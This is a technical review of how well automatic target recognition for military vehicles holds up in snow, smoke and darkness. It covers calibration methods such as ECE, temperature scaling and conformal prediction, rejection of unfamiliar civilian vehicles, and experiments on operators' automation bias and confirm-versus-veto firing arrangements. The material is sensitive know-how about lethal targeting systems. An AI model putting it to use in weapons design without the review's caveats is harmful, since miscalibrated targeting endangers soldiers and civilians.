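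Retraining the whole of one network on military vehicles made it more accurate on both clear and snowy images. It classified 55.6% of the unaltered images correctly before the retraining and 93.3% afterwards. The share of this accuracy that it kept under snow fell from 54.0% to 44.5%, but its average accuracy under snow still rose, from about 30% (54.0% of 55.6%) to about 42% (44.5% of 93.3%). The retrained model's accuracy on clear images greatly overstated how well it would do in snow.

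Retraining only the final layer was riskier. It raised accuracy on unaltered images to 84.0% according to the paper's results table, or 88.0% according to its abstract. But with snow covering 30% of the image, accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the model without extra training. An engineer who tested only on unaltered images would have chosen a version that did worse in moderately bad conditions.

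None of the patterns behaves like smoke, which usually weakens contrast over a whole area. A grey pixel removes all information at one point and leaves the next pixel intact. Real snow also moves between video frames, so a system could combine several frames to recover hidden details. The paper gives overall accuracy but no confusion matrix, so we cannot tell whether snow made models confuse a T-72 with a T-90 or with a Leopard 2. Confusing a T-72 with a Leopard 2 would be far more dangerous in a war where one side uses T-72s and the other uses Leopard 2s.

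Research on foliage also relies on artificial scenes. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) placed computer-generated people among computer-generated trees as a first check before drone flights in real forests.

### Real images at night

Night does not necessarily make thermal recognition harder. In the Army's desert recordings at 5 kilometres, YOLOatr scored higher at night than by day, perhaps because the ground cools after dark and warm vehicles stand out more against it.

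Combining a thermal and a visible camera can help further. Carnegie Mellon University's *Experiment Results* compares detectors on road images that the camera maker FLIR recorded with both kinds of camera. The researchers' own methods for combining the two cameras did best. A detector trained only on thermal images also beat all the earlier methods, including those that used both cameras. The researchers attribute this mainly to better training and a better starting network, so it does not show that the visible camera was useless.

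The road images had no labels for day or night, so the researchers had to add them by hand. Such labels are too coarse to predict performance in a particular place. A lit street and a moonless field are both "night", but a visible-light camera might collect thousands of times more light on the street.

One way to combine two sensors is to have a network merge their images, or the images' features, before it looks for objects. Another is to give each sensor its own detector and have a further program combine their lists of objects. *Evaluating an Adaptive Multispectral Turret System for Autonomous Tracking* (2025) reports earlier findings that the second approach can be fast and can tolerate the failure of one sensor. It also notes that few studies measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which is a serious omission for short-range recognition.

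Tests of emergency braking in cars provide some evidence about recognition at short range in the dark. According to All About Industries' *Driver assistance systems recognize pedestrians at night*, a research vehicle with thermal, radar and visible sensors passed every test by day and night. Systems with only radar and visible cameras failed several of the night tests and depended heavily on the headlights. The target was a dummy with the heat pattern of a human body, which suits a thermal camera well.

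A braking system only has to detect that a person is in the way, not decide whether the person is a soldier or which side the soldier is on. The FLIR road images also contain only broad classes, so neither test measures how well software identifies military vehicles in the dark.

### Colour photographs altered to look like night or thermal images

Because real images of military vehicles in poor conditions are scarce, some researchers make substitutes from ordinary photographs. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) started with KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with seven classes, including tanks, artillery and soldiers. They made four versions of the images and trained a separate YOLOv11 detector on each.

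| Version | How they made it | mAP | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey | Removed the colour | 0.603 | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| "Thermal" | Turned the image grey, then added false colours | 0.680 | 0.752 | 0.623 |
| "Night vision" | Turned it grey, brightened it and tinted it green | 0.701 | 0.713 | 0.662 |
| Mild fog and blur | Added slight fog, blur and contrast changes | 0.694 | 0.624 | 0.555 |

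The "thermal" version contains no information about heat. It assigns a false colour to each shade of grey, which depends on reflected light. A cold white van would look hot and a dark tank with its engine running would look cold, the opposite of what a real thermal camera would show.

The "thermal" score was 0.077 higher than the grey one, but thermal imaging cannot explain the difference. The "thermal" images were grey images turned into false colours, which cannot add information either. The researchers also stretched the contrast, which may have made learning easier, and a detector designed for colour images may work better with false colours. Some of the difference could also be due to chance in training.

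The "night vision" images have a similar problem. They are daytime photographs that the researchers brightened, and they lack the noise of images taken in the dark. The detector's score on these images is the highest in the table, but it is no evidence that the detector would work at night.

Training a separate copy of the detector on each version measures how well it can learn from altered images, but a soldier needs to know how a detector trained on clear images performs on degraded ones. Shuvo and colleagues also give no score for the original colour images, so there is no baseline for measuring a loss. The ranking of the versions depends on the measure used, as the version with fog and blur came second on mAP but had the lowest precision and recall.

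*HorusEye* (Yara, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models on 3,811 photographs of people, with the clear images as a baseline, and on versions with simulated fog, simulated smoke and "thermal" imaging. The models had to draw a box around the person described by a short phrase. The score is the average overlap between the model's box and the correct one.

| Model | Clear | Fog | Smoke | "Thermal" |
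| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.638 | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.214 |

Yara concludes that thermal imagery is the hardest condition, but the experiment measured the effect of removing colour, because its formula for the "thermal" images is the standard one for turning a colour photograph grey. Losing colour could have a severe effect in a task where a phrase such as "the man in the red jacket" may be the only way to tell two people apart. A real thermal camera would also lose the jacket's colour, but it would show body heat, which might make the people much easier to find.

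The fog and smoke results are more informative because those versions at least imitate a loss of contrast. Fog reduced Gemini's score by about 10% and smoke by 11%, while Qwen2-VL lost only 2% and 7%. These losses are for a single, moderate setting, which the study did not compare with real smoke. Feng and colleagues found a gap between simulated haze and real fog, so the losses in real smoke could be considerably larger.

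Simulating the heat is a better approach. Kim, Song and Kim, in *Infrared Variation Optimized Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, used a program that calculates an infrared image from the target, the camera and the atmosphere. They made images of 16 vehicles, including a T-72, a BMP-3 and a bus, then added noise and blur. Blur did the most harm to a network that relied on edges, and noise to one that relied on the direction of edges. Smoothing the images and standardising their contrast gave the best results in both cases.

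The test images were the training images with noise and blur added, so the network never had to recognise a vehicle from a new angle or at a new temperature. Kim and colleagues also did not test it on images from a real thermal camera.

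## Calibration tests: whether confidence falls when accuracy falls

Detectors and classifiers give more wrong answers in fog, snow and smoke. This does less harm if their confidence falls with their accuracy, because the system can then withhold low-confidence answers. Calibration tests measure whether confidence falls enough to match the loss of accuracy. In most tests on degraded images, it does not.

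### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts a system's answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins that are each 0.1 wide. In each bin, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

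where n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

Suppose a test contains 900 clear images and 100 smoky ones, with these results:

| Images | Number | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Smoky | 100 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.03 |

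In smoke, confidence falls by only 0.05, while accuracy falls by 0.35. With a firing threshold of 0.8, all 100 answers on smoky images would pass, and 45 of them would be wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy across all images is only 0.03, but this depends on the mix of images and would be 0.15 if half of them were smoky.

Pooling clear and smoky images can even hide overconfidence in smoke completely. Suppose the system reports a confidence of 0.85 for every image and is right on 88% of the 900 clear images and 58% of the 100 smoky ones. It is right on 850 of the 1,000 images, so its ECE is zero, although its confidence on the smoky images is 0.27 too high.

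A tester can avoid this by calculating the error separately for each condition. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a study of networks that label satellite images pixel by pixel, calculates it separately for cloudy and cloud-free regions. A test of target recognition could do the same for thin smoke, thick smoke and darkness.

A low ECE does not make a system useful. If half the objects in a test are hostile, software that always answers "hostile" with a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

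### Calibration of detectors

A detector can report any number of boxes in an image, so its version of the measure, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), compares confidence with precision. Of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should match a real object. Missed objects have no box, so they don't affect D-ECE. A detector that misses half the vehicles in smoke could still have a perfect D-ECE if its confidence in the boxes it reports matched their precision, so the tester also needs its recall.

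A box can match an object and still be badly placed. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for self-driving cars and also used a measure that scores position. A matched box gets a credit of 1 if its centre is exactly right, falling to 0 if it is 2 metres off. A false box gets 0. Suppose a detector reports ten boxes at a confidence of 0.8, and eight of them match a vehicle but are half a metre off. The gap in D-ECE is zero because 80% of the boxes match. In the location-aware measure, each matched box gets a credit of 0.75, so the average over all ten is 0.6 and the gap is 0.2.

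On ordinary road scenes, the camera-based detector had a calibration error of 0.086 on D-ECE and 0.272 on the location-aware measure. A detector that used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had errors of 0.155 and 0.174.

Testers can also sort boxes by their position or shape. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors are generally less well calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle. This could matter at short range, where a vehicle often extends beyond the frame.

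### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Modern work on calibration began in 2017, when Guo and colleagues introduced the current form of expected calibration error (ECE). They concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident, according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Overconfidence can develop late in training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest after about 60 of 200 passes through the training images. After that, accuracy rose only slightly, while the network became almost as confident about difficult images as about easy ones.

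Their remedy is to save a copy of the network when it is best calibrated, then penalise later training for moving away from that copy's predictions. This cut ECE from 0.034 to 0.005, while accuracy stayed at about 94.6%. With a later copy as the reference, ECE was 0.021. The method also had a lower ECE than most competing methods on images with artificial noise, blur and brightness changes.

Temperature scaling is a simpler remedy, and it has nothing to do with heat. A network first calculates a raw score z for each class and then converts the raw scores into confidences that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before this conversion:

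confidence in class k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

If two classes have raw scores of 4 and 2, the confidence in the first is 0.88 when T is 1 and 0.73 when T is 2. The tester chooses the T that best fits labelled images the network has not trained on. Dividing the scores by T does not change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

A single T cannot correct both the clear and the smoky images in the earlier example. With two classes, a T of about 8.6 reduces the smoky confidence from 0.85 to 0.55. It also reduces the clear confidence from 0.90 to 0.56, although those answers are right 90% of the time. A tester who uses only clear images to choose T gets 1, which changes nothing. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors cope with new conditions, points out that temperature scaling relies on calibration images from the same distribution as the images in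 use.

### Tests on degraded images

According to Xie and colleagues, a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues found that corrections fitted after training perform poorly under distribution shift. Newer tests have had more mixed results.

Beemelmanns and colleagues trained their two detectors on nuScenes, a collection of city driving scenes. They used 40% of the validation scenes to fit the corrections and 60% to test them. They then repeated the test on scenes with ten kinds of simulated corruption, each at three levels of severity. The table gives D-ECE.

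| Correction | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.155 | 0.225 |
| Temperature scaling, one T for all classes | 0.079 | 0.123 | 0.101 | 0.158 |
| Temperature scaling, one T per class | 0.053 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.134 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Density-aware isotonic regression per class | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.069 |

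Isotonic regression replaces each confidence score with the precision the detector achieved at about that score on the calibration scenes. If one detection scored higher than another, its corrected score is never the lower of the two. The proposed density-aware version also uses how closely the network's internal representation of an object resembles those of objects it detected correctly in training.

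The corrections still helped on corrupted scenes, but much less than the results on ordinary scenes would suggest. With isotonic regression for each class, the error on corrupted scenes was 2.5 times as high as on ordinary scenes for the camera and almost four times as high for lidar. Fitting a separate correction for each class helped more than using the density information. Common classes dominate a shared correction, so it could work poorly for friendly tanks if most of the calibration images showed hostile ones.

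The density information helped more when the researchers fitted the corrections in Boston and tested the camera detector in Singapore, where it reduced the error of isotonic regression from 0.051 to 0.036.

These figures are averages over all the corruptions, so they do not give the error in any one condition, such as darkness. They are also averages over reporting thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. A firing threshold might be higher, such as 0.95, and answers that confident could be better or worse calibrated than the average.

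Temperature scaling made calibration worse in one experiment in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption at five levels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, accuracy under corruption was 24% and ECE was 0.258. Temperature scaling raised ECE to 0.362, apparently because the temperature that suited clean images made the network more confident.

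In other cases, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.412 to 0.133 on corrupted photographs from CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, and from 0.150 to 0.036 on pictures from unfamiliar wildlife cameras. A good result on clean images therefore does not predict whether temperature scaling will improve or worsen calibration on degraded ones.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose removing fine detail from some of the training images so that the network relies more on overall shape. Their method also adjusts any training step that would worsen calibration on the unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network's accuracy fell from 95% on clean images to 75% on corrupted ones, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.068. When fine detail was not removed in training, ECE on the corrupted images was 0.186. The method could be less suitable for identifying vehicles, because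 fine detail may be all that distinguishes a T-72 from a T-62.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the confidences of several networks, usually trained from different random starting points. If one network gives "tank" a confidence of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the system can withhold its answer.

Averaging the confidence of several networks works only if they disagree when they are wrong. Networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If they all mistake a truck in smoke for a tank with a confidence of 0.9, the average is still 0.9.

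When several detectors are combined, the software must also match the boxes that belong to the same object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) assigns a confidence of 0 to any network that reports no box for an object. If three of five networks report a vehicle at 0.9 and two miss it, the combined confidence is 0.54.

In road tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, combining six networks in an ensemble made the camera detector worse. On ordinary scenes, its calibration error (D-ECE) rose from 0.086 to 0.091 and its accuracy (mAP) fell from 0.383 to 0.332. They attribute this to the grouping step, which merged objects that stood close together. Vehicles in a tight column could cause the same problem. Speed is less of an obstacle, because six networks as fast as YOLOatr would take about 30 milliseconds per image if run one after another.

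### Corrections for measured smoke and light

If calibration depends on the smoke, the system can use a different correction for each level of smoke. The tester records the transmittance for every calibration image, groups the images by transmittance and finds the best T for each group. In use, the system measures the transmittance and applies the T for that level. In the earlier example, T would be 1 in clear air and 8.6 in smoke. This would not make the smoky answers more accurate, but it would lower their confidence to 0.55, so the system would withhold them.

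The same method works with measured light levels, but the measurement has to describe the path between the sensor and the target. This is difficult in patchy smoke, as the Army experiment with two lasers showed. The calibration images must also include the same type of smoke, since two smokes that look alike can affect a thermal image differently.

Each group also needs enough images. With 100 independent images and an accuracy of 55%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

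This approach appears to have no published test on military vehicles in measured smoke. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) tests a related method that needs no smoke meter. The software compares the incoming images with several prepared calibration sets and uses the set that resembles them most. A sample of 100 images was enough to choose a set. A video camera records that many in about three seconds, but the frames would be nearly identical, unlike the varied photographs in the experiment. Three seconds may also be most of the time available at short range.

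Another approach is to monitor calibration during use, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes, and recalibrate when it deteriorates. But this requires the true identity of the objects, which in combat may become known only late or never.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that, because calibration is imprecise, a safety requirement should state how many errors may remain and how many correct answers the system must keep, rather than simply name a confidence threshold. Engineers then have to find a suitable threshold each time they retrain the network.

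### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible classes instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a guarantee of 90%, a tester could proceed as follows.

1. Take 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on. For each, subtract the network's confidence in the correct class from 1. The result is high when the network did badly.
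2. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.6.
3. For each new image, include every class whose confidence is at least 1 − 0.6, or 0.4.

An image with confidences of 0.55 for "hostile tank" and 0.42 for "friendly tank" gets both labels. The system can treat this as a non-declaration.

The guarantee holds even if the network's confidences are not calibrated, but it requires the new image to be exchangeable with the 99 calibration images, which means that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's result is then equally likely to take each of the 100 places in the sorted list. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the set contains the correct class.

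This argument fails in smoke if the calibration images are clear. The network's confidence in the correct class tends to be lower in smoke, so a smoky image is more likely to fall near the top of the list. If the correct class reaches a confidence of 0.4 in only 60% of smoky images, the set contains it only 60% of the time. The stated coverage remains 90%, and nothing in the output shows that the actual coverage is lower.

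Adding smoky images to the calibration set restores the guarantee only on average across clear and smoky images. With nine clear images for every smoky one, the prediction sets could contain the correct class 94% of the time in clear air and 54% in smoke, which averages 90%. A tester can calibrate separately on smoky images, but the smoky images encountered in use must then be exchangeable with those used for calibration. The guarantee can also fail in clear air if half the vehicles in the calibration images are friendly and almost none on the road are.

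Even when the guarantee holds, it covers all the sets together, whereas a system would fire only when a set contains a single class. Suppose 80 of 100 sets contain one class and 20 contain two. If 90 sets include the right class, and all 20 of the two-class sets are among them, only 70 of the 80 single-class sets are right, or 87.5%.

### Military radar and infrared images

Published calibration tests on military images seem to be very rare. Lee and Kim (2025) reported one in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, using MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. The training images show the vehicles from 15 degrees above the horizontal, and the test images from 17 and 30 degrees.

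| Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard convolutional network | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| All-convolutional network | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The all-convolutional network was nearly perfect on the training and validation images but right on only 76% of the test images. Its test accuracy had been 93% one pass through the training images earlier. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.95. An engineer with only the validation results would have had no warning of either problem.

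Temperature scaling nearly doubled the calibration error of the standard network, which was right on 98% of the test images. This network had classified every validation image correctly, so fitting the temperature T to those images raised its confidence and gave a T of 0.03. At that value, raw scores of 4 and 2 give a confidence of practically 1. Lee and Kim propose a method that predicts the gap between confidence and accuracy from the internal features of every layer of the network. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the worst network to 0.085, which is still high.

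These results show that networks that recognize military vehicles can be badly overconfident after a change in viewing angle. They provide no evidence about smoke or darkness.

The closest infrared test covers people rather than vehicles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave a detector the measured temperature difference between each person and the surroundings. Its mAP was 0.022 higher than with a similar signal taken from the greyscale image, but its ECE was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when they shuffled these differences among the people or removed their absolute scale. Better detection can therefore come with worse calibration. The measured temperatures may not explain the gain in mAP, since random values raised it by another 0.034.

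The road tests are the best available substitute for tests in smoke. They used similar kinds of network, and they suggest that a recognition system calibrated in clear air would probably be overconfident in smoke. They cannot show by how much, because the corruptions were simulated and the classes were things like cars and traffic cones. Overconfidence is also not certain. The thermal drone detector that missed 93% of drones on a new camera had given most of them scores that were too low, an error that leads to missed targets rather than wrong shots.

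### Objects of no known class

All these measures concern objects that belong to one of the system's classes. The system can still be highly confident that an unfamiliar civilian van is a tank, because the conversion from raw scores to confidences depends only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of 3, 0 and 0 give the first class a confidence of 0.91, and so do scores of −2, −5 and −5, although in the second case the object matches none of the classes well. Conformal prediction does not help, because its set can contain only known classes.

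The simplest way to reject unknown objects is to set a minimum confidence. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, tested this on MSTAR. They trained a network on five of the ten classes (a self-propelled gun and four light armoured vehicles), then tested it on all ten. Confidence separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well, but much less well when they trained the network on the other five classes instead.

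The best threshold hardly changed between the two tests, so an engineer who had run only the first would have had no reason to doubt it. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers chose each threshold using the unknown vehicles, which nobody can do for a vehicle that has yet to appear. MSTAR is a poor guide to civilian traffic, because only a truck and a bulldozer resemble civilian vehicles among the ten classes listed in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023).

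Better calibration on known classes does little to stop a network from accepting unfamiliar objects. Xie and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the ordinary network also accepted 61% of unfamiliar ones. Their own method reduced ECE on familiar images to about a sixth, but the network still accepted 60% of unfamiliar ones. With the best method they compared, it accepted 57%. If the ordinary network's rates applied on a road with 100 known military vehicles and 900 unfamiliar civilian ones, it would accept 95 military vehicles and about 550 civilian ones.

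Other methods compare the network's internal description of an object with the average for each known class, and reject the object if its description is far from all of them. Lee and Kim expect the performance of these methods to depend on the type of unknown vehicle too. They propose using the differences between pairs of descriptions, and report that this makes rejection more stable.

Smoke would make any of these methods harder to use, because a known tank seen through smoke can also be far from the average for tanks in clear air. The system might then reject the tank as unknown. Loosening the limit to accept such tanks would let in more of the unfamiliar vehicles it is meant to exclude.

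## Experiments on people working with automated identification

A person has to identify the object when the software gives no answer because its confidence is low, and an operator may be the last person who can stop the shot when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In both cases, the result depends on how well people judge difficult images and whether they notice the software's mistakes.

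Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an aid that is better than they are. Experimenters study both by giving people an aid with a known error rate and measuring how closely they follow it.

### Soldiers firing with an identification aid

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, Kogler (2003) had twelve military police soldiers fire live ammunition at pop-up targets on a US Army range. The targets were 75 to 200 metres away and stayed up for three to four seconds, or until a soldier hit them. In each run, ten targets had an enemy camouflage pattern and five had a friendly one. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and to avoid shooting friends.

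The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. The 2% goggles came close to the light level at dusk. In some runs, the soldiers could press a switch on the rifle to query a target and hear "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. This imitated a system in which friendly soldiers carry a transponder that answers a laser signal. One version of the aid recognised all five friendly targets and the other recognised three. Kogler told the soldiers before each run which version they had.

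The table shows how many of the 60 friendly targets in each condition the soldiers fired on.

| Light through the goggles | No aid | Aid that recognised 60% of friends | Aid that recognised 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 20 (33%) | 9 (15%) | 0 |
| 10% | 22 (37%) | 12 (20%) | 0 |
| 2% | 41 (68%) | 17 (28%) | 0 |

The perfect aid eliminated friendly fire, and the faulty one cut it by more than half. Individual soldiers differed widely; with the clearest goggles and no aid, two fired on all five friendly targets and four fired on none.

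Kogler calls the faulty aid "60% reliable", but this figure covers only the friendly targets. The aid also answered "unknown" for all ten enemies, so it gave the best available answer for 13 of the 15 targets, or 87%. "Friend" was always right, while "unknown" meant an enemy in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%. With ten friends and five enemies instead, the same aid would answer "unknown" for four friends and five enemies, so "unknown" would mean an enemy only 56% of the time. A soldier who had learned to shoot on "unknown" in the first mix would then shoot at four friends instead of two.

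According to Monfort (2017), *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, earlier reviews found that an aid starts to help rather than hinder at about 70% reliability. Kogler's faulty aid is below that threshold if reliability is calculated for friendly targets only, but well above it if all targets are included. Monfort warns that the 70% figure is an average over very different studies and needs checking before anyone applies it to vehicle identification.

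### How many of the aid's errors the soldiers corrected

In Kogler's experiment, a weapon with no human check that fired on every "unknown" from the faulty aid would have fired on 24 of the 60 friendly targets at each light level. The soldiers fired on 9 with the clearest goggles, 12 with the middle ones and 17 with the darkest. They therefore corrected the aid by holding fire on at least 15 (about 63%), 12 (50%) and 7 (about 29%) of the 24 unrecognised friends, respectively.

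These percentages assume that the soldiers never fired after hearing "friend". That is likely, because the faulty aid failed to recognise two friends in each run, and no soldier fired on more than two. But the soldiers may not have identified every friend they spared. Some targets probably dropped out of sight before the soldiers could decide, since the soldiers also failed to engage about 12% of the enemies in these runs.

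The soldiers said they relied more on the aid as the light fell. On average, they attributed just over half of their decisions to their own eyesight with the clearest goggles and about 18% with the darkest. This was sensible with the perfect aid, but with the faulty one it meant relying on an "unknown" response when they were least able to see that the target was a friend.

The rise from 9 to 17 could be partly chance, because there were only twelve soldiers and Kogler's follow-up test found no significant difference between the three light levels when they used the faulty aid. The difference between having a perfect aid and having none is far too large to be explained by chance.

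The goggles are also a mild substitute for smoke, because they dim the scene without reducing its contrast as pale smoke does. A transponder's reply doesn't depend on visibility, and Kogler fixed the aid's error rate in advance, so it was the same in every light. An image classifier would probably make more errors in the dark, when its operator also makes more.

### Why better software can produce more false alarms

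Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested twelve expert radar image analysts, who worked with ATR markings of varying reliability. When the markings were more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such results, separates two things that a simple count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion is how much evidence the person demands before answering "target". Analysts calculate sensitivity as

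d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of targets that the person reports, F is the share of non-targets that the person wrongly reports, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. An analyst with H of 84% and F of 16% has a d′ of about 2. If the analyst relaxes the criterion, H might rise to 93% and F to 30%, but d′ is still about 2. The analyst reports more targets without having become any better at recognising them.

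On a road where 1 object in 20 is hostile, the first analyst's reports would be right 22% of the time and the second's 14%, though a buyer who counted only the targets found would see an improvement. Setter and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the markings mainly affected the analysts' criterion rather than their performance itself.

The same thing can happen when the software detects targets without identifying them. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, put 28 soldiers in an immersive simulation by day and night. The software only marked human figures, but in some conditions it was more likely to mark friends than enemies, and in others the reverse.

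Hollands told Motherboard in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, apparently about this experiment, that people found many more targets with the aid than without it, whatever its bias. When the researchers told people about the bias, they became more likely to identify targets in line with it.

A mark from the software is some evidence that a figure is an enemy, but the evidence can be weak. Suppose the software marks 90% of enemies and 60% of friends, and there are equal numbers of both. A marked figure is then an enemy with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. That is slightly higher than the 50% the soldier started with, and far too low to justify firing. If the soldier treated the mark as an identification and fired at every marked figure, 40% of those figures would be friends.

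### Showing people how reliable the aid is

Early experiments gave reason to doubt that telling operators how often the software is right would lead them to adjust how much they rely on it. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) tested aids that were right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Kogler gives the highest level as 100% and reports that college students looked at landscapes and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students relied too heavily on the aid more often than they relied on it too little, even when its reliability was very low, and they were not especially sensitive to the difference between a good aid and a bad one.

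Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) followed this with three studies, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma did a similar search task. The studies linked reliance on the aid to trust in it. But trust alone is not a useful target for a designer, because the number of wrong shots depends on whether the aid is reliable enough to justify the operator's trust.

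A display can show a separate confidence level for each target identification instead of one number for all of them. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested such a display in virtual reality with 36 active-duty soldiers, of whom 29 provided usable data. A figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friend or enemy. Soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian, and they earned points for good performance.

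The software always drew a box around the figure. In two of the three conditions it also showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, either as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

Soldiers made errors on 40% of the figures that started far away and 30% of those that started near. These rates were high partly because some figures wore a nearly even mixture of the two patterns, but soldiers were wrong 27% of the time even when a figure wore only one pattern. There was little evidence that either display reduced errors overall.

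The displays may have changed which errors the soldiers made. The table shows how often each answer was wrong for figures with a pure pattern.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" wrong | "Friend" wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m | Box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m | Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
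| 75 m | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

When the soldiers saw only a box, they were cautious about answering "enemy", and fewer of those answers were wrong. For distant figures, this caution disappeared when they also saw an estimate. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as a sign that soldiers trust the software more when the target is hard to see. Losing this caution increases the risk of friendly fire, because a soldier who mistakes a friend for an enemy may shoot.

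The evidence is weak, though. The plausible ranges for the 18% (6% to 34%) and the 33% (20% to 47%) overlap widely. The paper gives a range of 1% to 22% for the 39%, which cannot be right because it excludes 39%. Soldiers also answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when the estimate was at its least accurate. The paper does not report how accurate the estimate was at the moment of each answer, so it is unclear whether soldiers were unreasonable to follow it.

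The confidence an aid displays also affects how people respond to it. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people advice from an imperfect aid, which they presented as an expert or a novice with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. People were more willing to follow the aid when it was presented as an expert with high confidence. Displaying confidence is useful if the figure is accurate, but calibration tests suggest that it often isn't for degraded images, where it would encourage people to follow the software's least reliable answers.

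An error rate learned in training has a similar weakness, because drifting smoke can change an ATR system's actual error rate within seconds. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, point out that people need to adjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. Kogler's soldiers had an easier task, because the error rate he gave them before each run was correct and did not change.

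### Confirming, vetoing and taking over

A weapon may be set to fire only if the operator confirms the identification, or to fire unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator runs out of time, the weapon does not fire under the first arrangement but does under the second.

Suppose software declares 1,000 objects hostile and is right about 900 of them. The operator finishes checking 70% of the declarations in time. Among those, the operator accepts 95% of the correct declarations and rejects 60% of the wrong ones.

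| Arrangement | Hostile objects fired on | Other objects fired on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 900 | 100 |
| Operator can veto | 869 | 58 |
| Operator must confirm | 599 | 28 |

Requiring confirmation instead of allowing a veto prevents 30 wrong shots but loses 270 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong shot is more than nine times as bad as a missed hostile object. Confirmation is therefore better at the 20 to 1 ratio used earlier. As the time for each check decreases, a weapon with a veto behaves more like a fully automatic one, while a weapon that needs confirmation fires less often.

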